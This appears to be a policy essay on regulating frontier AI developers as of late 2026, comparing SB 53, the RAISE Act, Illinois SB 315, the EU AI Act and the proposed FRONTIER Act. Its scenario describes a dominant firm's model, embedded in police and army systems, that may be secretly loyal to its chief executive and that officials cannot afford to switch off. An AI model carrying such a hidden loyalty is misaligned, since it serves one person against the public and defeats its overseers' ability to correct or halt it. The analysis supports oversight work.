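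The case shows that a general law can apply to an unreleased model, since one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was still internal. But that attack had a victim outside the company. A secret loyalty might harm nobody for years, and until it did, a prosecutor would have no incident to start from.

California also sued OpenAI, a company it depends on financially. The state attracted $366bn in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn a multi-billion-dollar budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Financial dependence therefore doesn't always stop a government from acting, though losing some tax revenue is much less frightening than losing software the police depend on.

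### Laws, bills and a voluntary accord

Several governments have written rules specifically for leading AI developers. This was the position in early December 2026:

| Instrument | Status | Who checks whom | Does it reach internal models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | State officials receive safety plans and incident reports from developers with over $500m in yearly revenue | Partly: developers send the state summaries of the risks they find in internal use |
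| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives similar disclosures | Partly: through incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; audits start in January 2028 | Independent auditors check developers with over $500m in revenue every year | Only as far as the developer's own safety rules cover them |
| European Union AI Act | The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026 | The Commission, or experts it appoints, can demand documents and test general-purpose models | Mostly not, until the developer puts the model on the EU market |
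| FRONTIER Act | Bill before the US House of Representatives, under revision | Yearly auditors for large developers; licensed verifiers for the largest | Yes, explicitly |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary | Evaluators that the six signatories choose | Each company decides |

Among the American laws, only Illinois's requires outside audits of developers. MINT Research reports that developers will have to publish summaries of these audits. The auditors will check whether a company followed its own safeguards, so a company with vague safeguards could pass easily.

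NPR reports that Europe's AI Act recommends outside evaluators for large developers but does not require them. A voluntary code asks companies that sign it to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access and time. The European Commission can itself examine a model's source code and order a company to withdraw a model from the market. These powers give it little control over a model that a developer uses only for its own research.

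Two other California bills, both from 2025, dealt with the auditors. SB 813 originally would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state, which would also have collected complaints about them. In July 2026, the office of Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, listed SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of state frontier-safety laws, but did not include SB 813 or AB 1405.

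The maximum penalties differ by more than a thousandfold. Under SB 53, California can seek up to $1m per violation, which is about ten minutes of Anthropic's revenue if it earns the $53bn that Goldman Sachs expects in 2026. New York's maximum is $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, which would be about $1.6bn for Anthropic at that revenue.

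The White House accord carries no penalty, but OpenAI has cited it as a reason for admitting its four outside assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI had promised outside access before it signed the accord, so signing may have changed little. Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators and that only legal mandates would change this.

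### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) goes further than anything else in the table in regulating AI that a company uses only internally. Large developers, meaning those that have spent at least $1bn on AI in three years, would have to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the results. The auditor could see unredacted records and speak to staff, but the developer could ban note-taking and copying.

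The largest developers, with over $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in AI spending over three years, would also need a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate, including for models it used only internally. It would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not edit unfavorable findings before officials saw them.

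A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only after a new finding. The company could demand a hearing and go to court. The fine for breaking an order would be up to $10m a day per violation. A year of maximum fines for one violation would equal about 7% of Anthropic's expected revenue.

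The definitions leave gaps where a dominant developer would be most dangerous. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1bn in property damage, through one of a few routes, including help with weapons, crimes that an AI commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping its developer's or user's control. A model that followed instructions to help its developer's chief executive take over a government might do none of these things. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would mostly not cover a president's own use of AI.

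The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. If software efficiency triples every year, in two years a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ calculations using about 1.1 × 10²⁵. A small but very capable internal model could then fall outside the rules even though its maker remained covered.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan introduced the bill in July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December. Democrats then won both houses of Congress, and Trahan began rewriting the bill. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, the new version would add audits of AI that helps build its successors, and Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. If the bill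 does not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January, it must start again.

A Senate draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The federal AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a working way to shut their systems down (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, has outlined a plan that addresses dominance directly. It would require AI companies to have federal charters and bar a chartered company from owning both computing infrastructure and the AI systems that run on it.

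At a panel in December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, and Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, both doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### An audit that fails an indispensable firm

Suppose Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act and one firm's AI is years ahead of every other. The police use it to dispatch patrols, and the army uses it to plan supplies and defend its networks. A licensed verifier then reports a 10% chance that the model is secretly loyal to the firm's chief executive.

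Suppose a secret loyalty, if real, would do 100 units of harm, and there is a 10% chance that it is real. The expected harm is 10 units. If the police and army had good alternatives, switching the system off might do only 2 units of harm, so officials should switch it off, even if the chance were only a little over 2%. Now suppose they have no good alternative. The old software is gone, few officers remember how to work without the system, and foreign hackers would attack the undefended networks at once. Switching it off would do 30 units of harm, so officials would have to be at least 30% sure that the loyalty was real.

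Once the army depends on the model, a secret loyalty is also more dangerous, because the model runs inside the army. If the harm doubled to 200, officials would need to be 15% sure before acting, which is still more than seven times the original threshold. The auditing experiments on secret loyalties suggest that reviewers could seldom give them that much certainty.

The bill would not help much. The commerce secretary could order a suspension, but the army would argue that its own use is lawful federal activity. Even if the secretary won that argument, nobody could replace such a system before a 45-day order expired. The secretary might instead forbid the firm to train new models while the current one kept running. That would stop the problem from spreading to the next generation, but would leave a suspect model in charge of the patrols. The firm would also warn, perhaps correctly, that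 without updates the army's defences would soon be out of date.

A dominant AI developer would not need to threaten anyone, because officials would know how much harm punishing it could do. Something similar happened in accounting. Arthur Andersen collapsed after prosecutors convicted it in 2002, leaving four large accounting firms in the United States. Three years later one of the four, KPMG, admitted criminal wrongdoing over tax shelters. Prosecutors took $456m and agreed not to seek a conviction if the firm reformed. Many observers thought the prosecutors feared leaving large companies with only three major auditors.

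Officials could have made switching off the AI less disruptive. The army could have given a tenth of its work to a weaker supplier, kept an older model that auditors had already examined, and practised working without AI several times a year. These precautions would waste some money every year, but no army could put them in place in the week after a failed audit.

A rule written before one firm became dominant would therefore not be enough on its own. Officials who were unwilling to switch the system off could waive the rule requiring it, or ask the verifier to look again. An early rule protects people later only if it also limits dependence on the firm, for example by forbidding the police to buy any system they could not do without for a month.

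Access rights are more useful if auditors get them before a firm becomes dominant, because the auditors can then keep their own records of how it trains its models. Auditors who arrive later would have only the firm's account of earlier training, and a secret loyalty may have entered the models several generations ago. The firm could still expel auditors who had been there throughout, but doing so would warn everyone that something was wrong.

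### The case against early rules

Companies may write the laws that cover them to suit themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the laws in New York and Illinois, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, has called for "reverse federalism", in which similar state laws set a national standard before Congress acts. Laws shaped by companies tend to require what the leading companies already do.

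Audit fees alone would probably not protect those companies from newcomers. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a basic audit at up to $600,000, which is 0.06% of the $1bn that a developer must spend before the FRONTIER Act's yearly audits apply. Jayapal's charters could be a much higher barrier, because a company worth $1bn or more would need Congress's approval, which an established company with lobbyists would get more easily than a newcomer. Although her plan could weaken a dominant firm by splitting it up, it could also protect the firm by keeping competitors out.

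A government might also abuse the rules. A president who favoured one developer could suspend its closest rival by claiming that the rival's model posed an imminent risk. If research were moving at ten times its normal speed, the favoured firm would make 15 months of ordinary progress during a 45-day suspension. The rival might win in court but already have lost the race, so a government that can pause one company can also choose which company wins.

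Recent events make this worry reasonable. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that Anthropic is challenging in court the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk after their dispute. In February the White House told a Utah legislative leader that Fiefia's AI safety bill was "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that an executive order of December 2025 had already set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws.

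The FRONTIER Act would limit the secretary's power. Each order would need stated reasons, the secretary would have to justify it at a hearing, and Congress would receive a copy. But a Commerce Department official would also license the verifiers and could revoke their licences, so the department would have power over both the companies and their verifiers.

Keeping the states involved would divide that power. The bill as introduced would stop states from adding their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's revisions would let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). AVERI had asked, in a statement on Capitol Releases, that no state law lapse until its federal replacement is ready. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, told the December panel that conflicting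 state rules hurt small businesses most. His point is fair for rules on chatbots and age checks, but the frontier-safety laws mostly cover companies with revenues over $500m.

A better reason to wait is that nobody yet knows how to do some of what the laws would require. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that one proposed framework relied on tests, measures of self-improvement and certified assessors that did not yet exist and would take years to build. A law that required today's tests could leave inspectors running them long after the tests had stopped working.

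The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this by licensing verifiers and letting them choose their methods. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praised that choice but wanted the government to be able to force repairs before a catastrophe was imminent. Trahan's revisions would let officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards. That power would be most useful before anyone depended on the developer, while repairs were still easy to make.

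Legislators already know how to write laws that grant rights of access, require record keeping, protect whistleblowers and limit how much the police may rely on one supplier, so they can pass these without waiting for better tests. They could leave pass marks for dangerous abilities to a regulator who can change them. A hostile government would still be a danger, but a right of access gives officials much less power over who wins than a right to halt development does.

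Delay matters more if research is accelerating. The first Illinois audits are 13 months away. In that time, a developer would make about two years of ordinary progress at METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed, and almost 11 years of it at ten times the normal speed. The FRONTIER Act would take longer. Officials would have six months to write the rules for verifiers, the largest developers would have a year after the first licence to hire one, and the first report could take another six months. Even if Congress passed the bill in January, the first verifier might not report until 2029.
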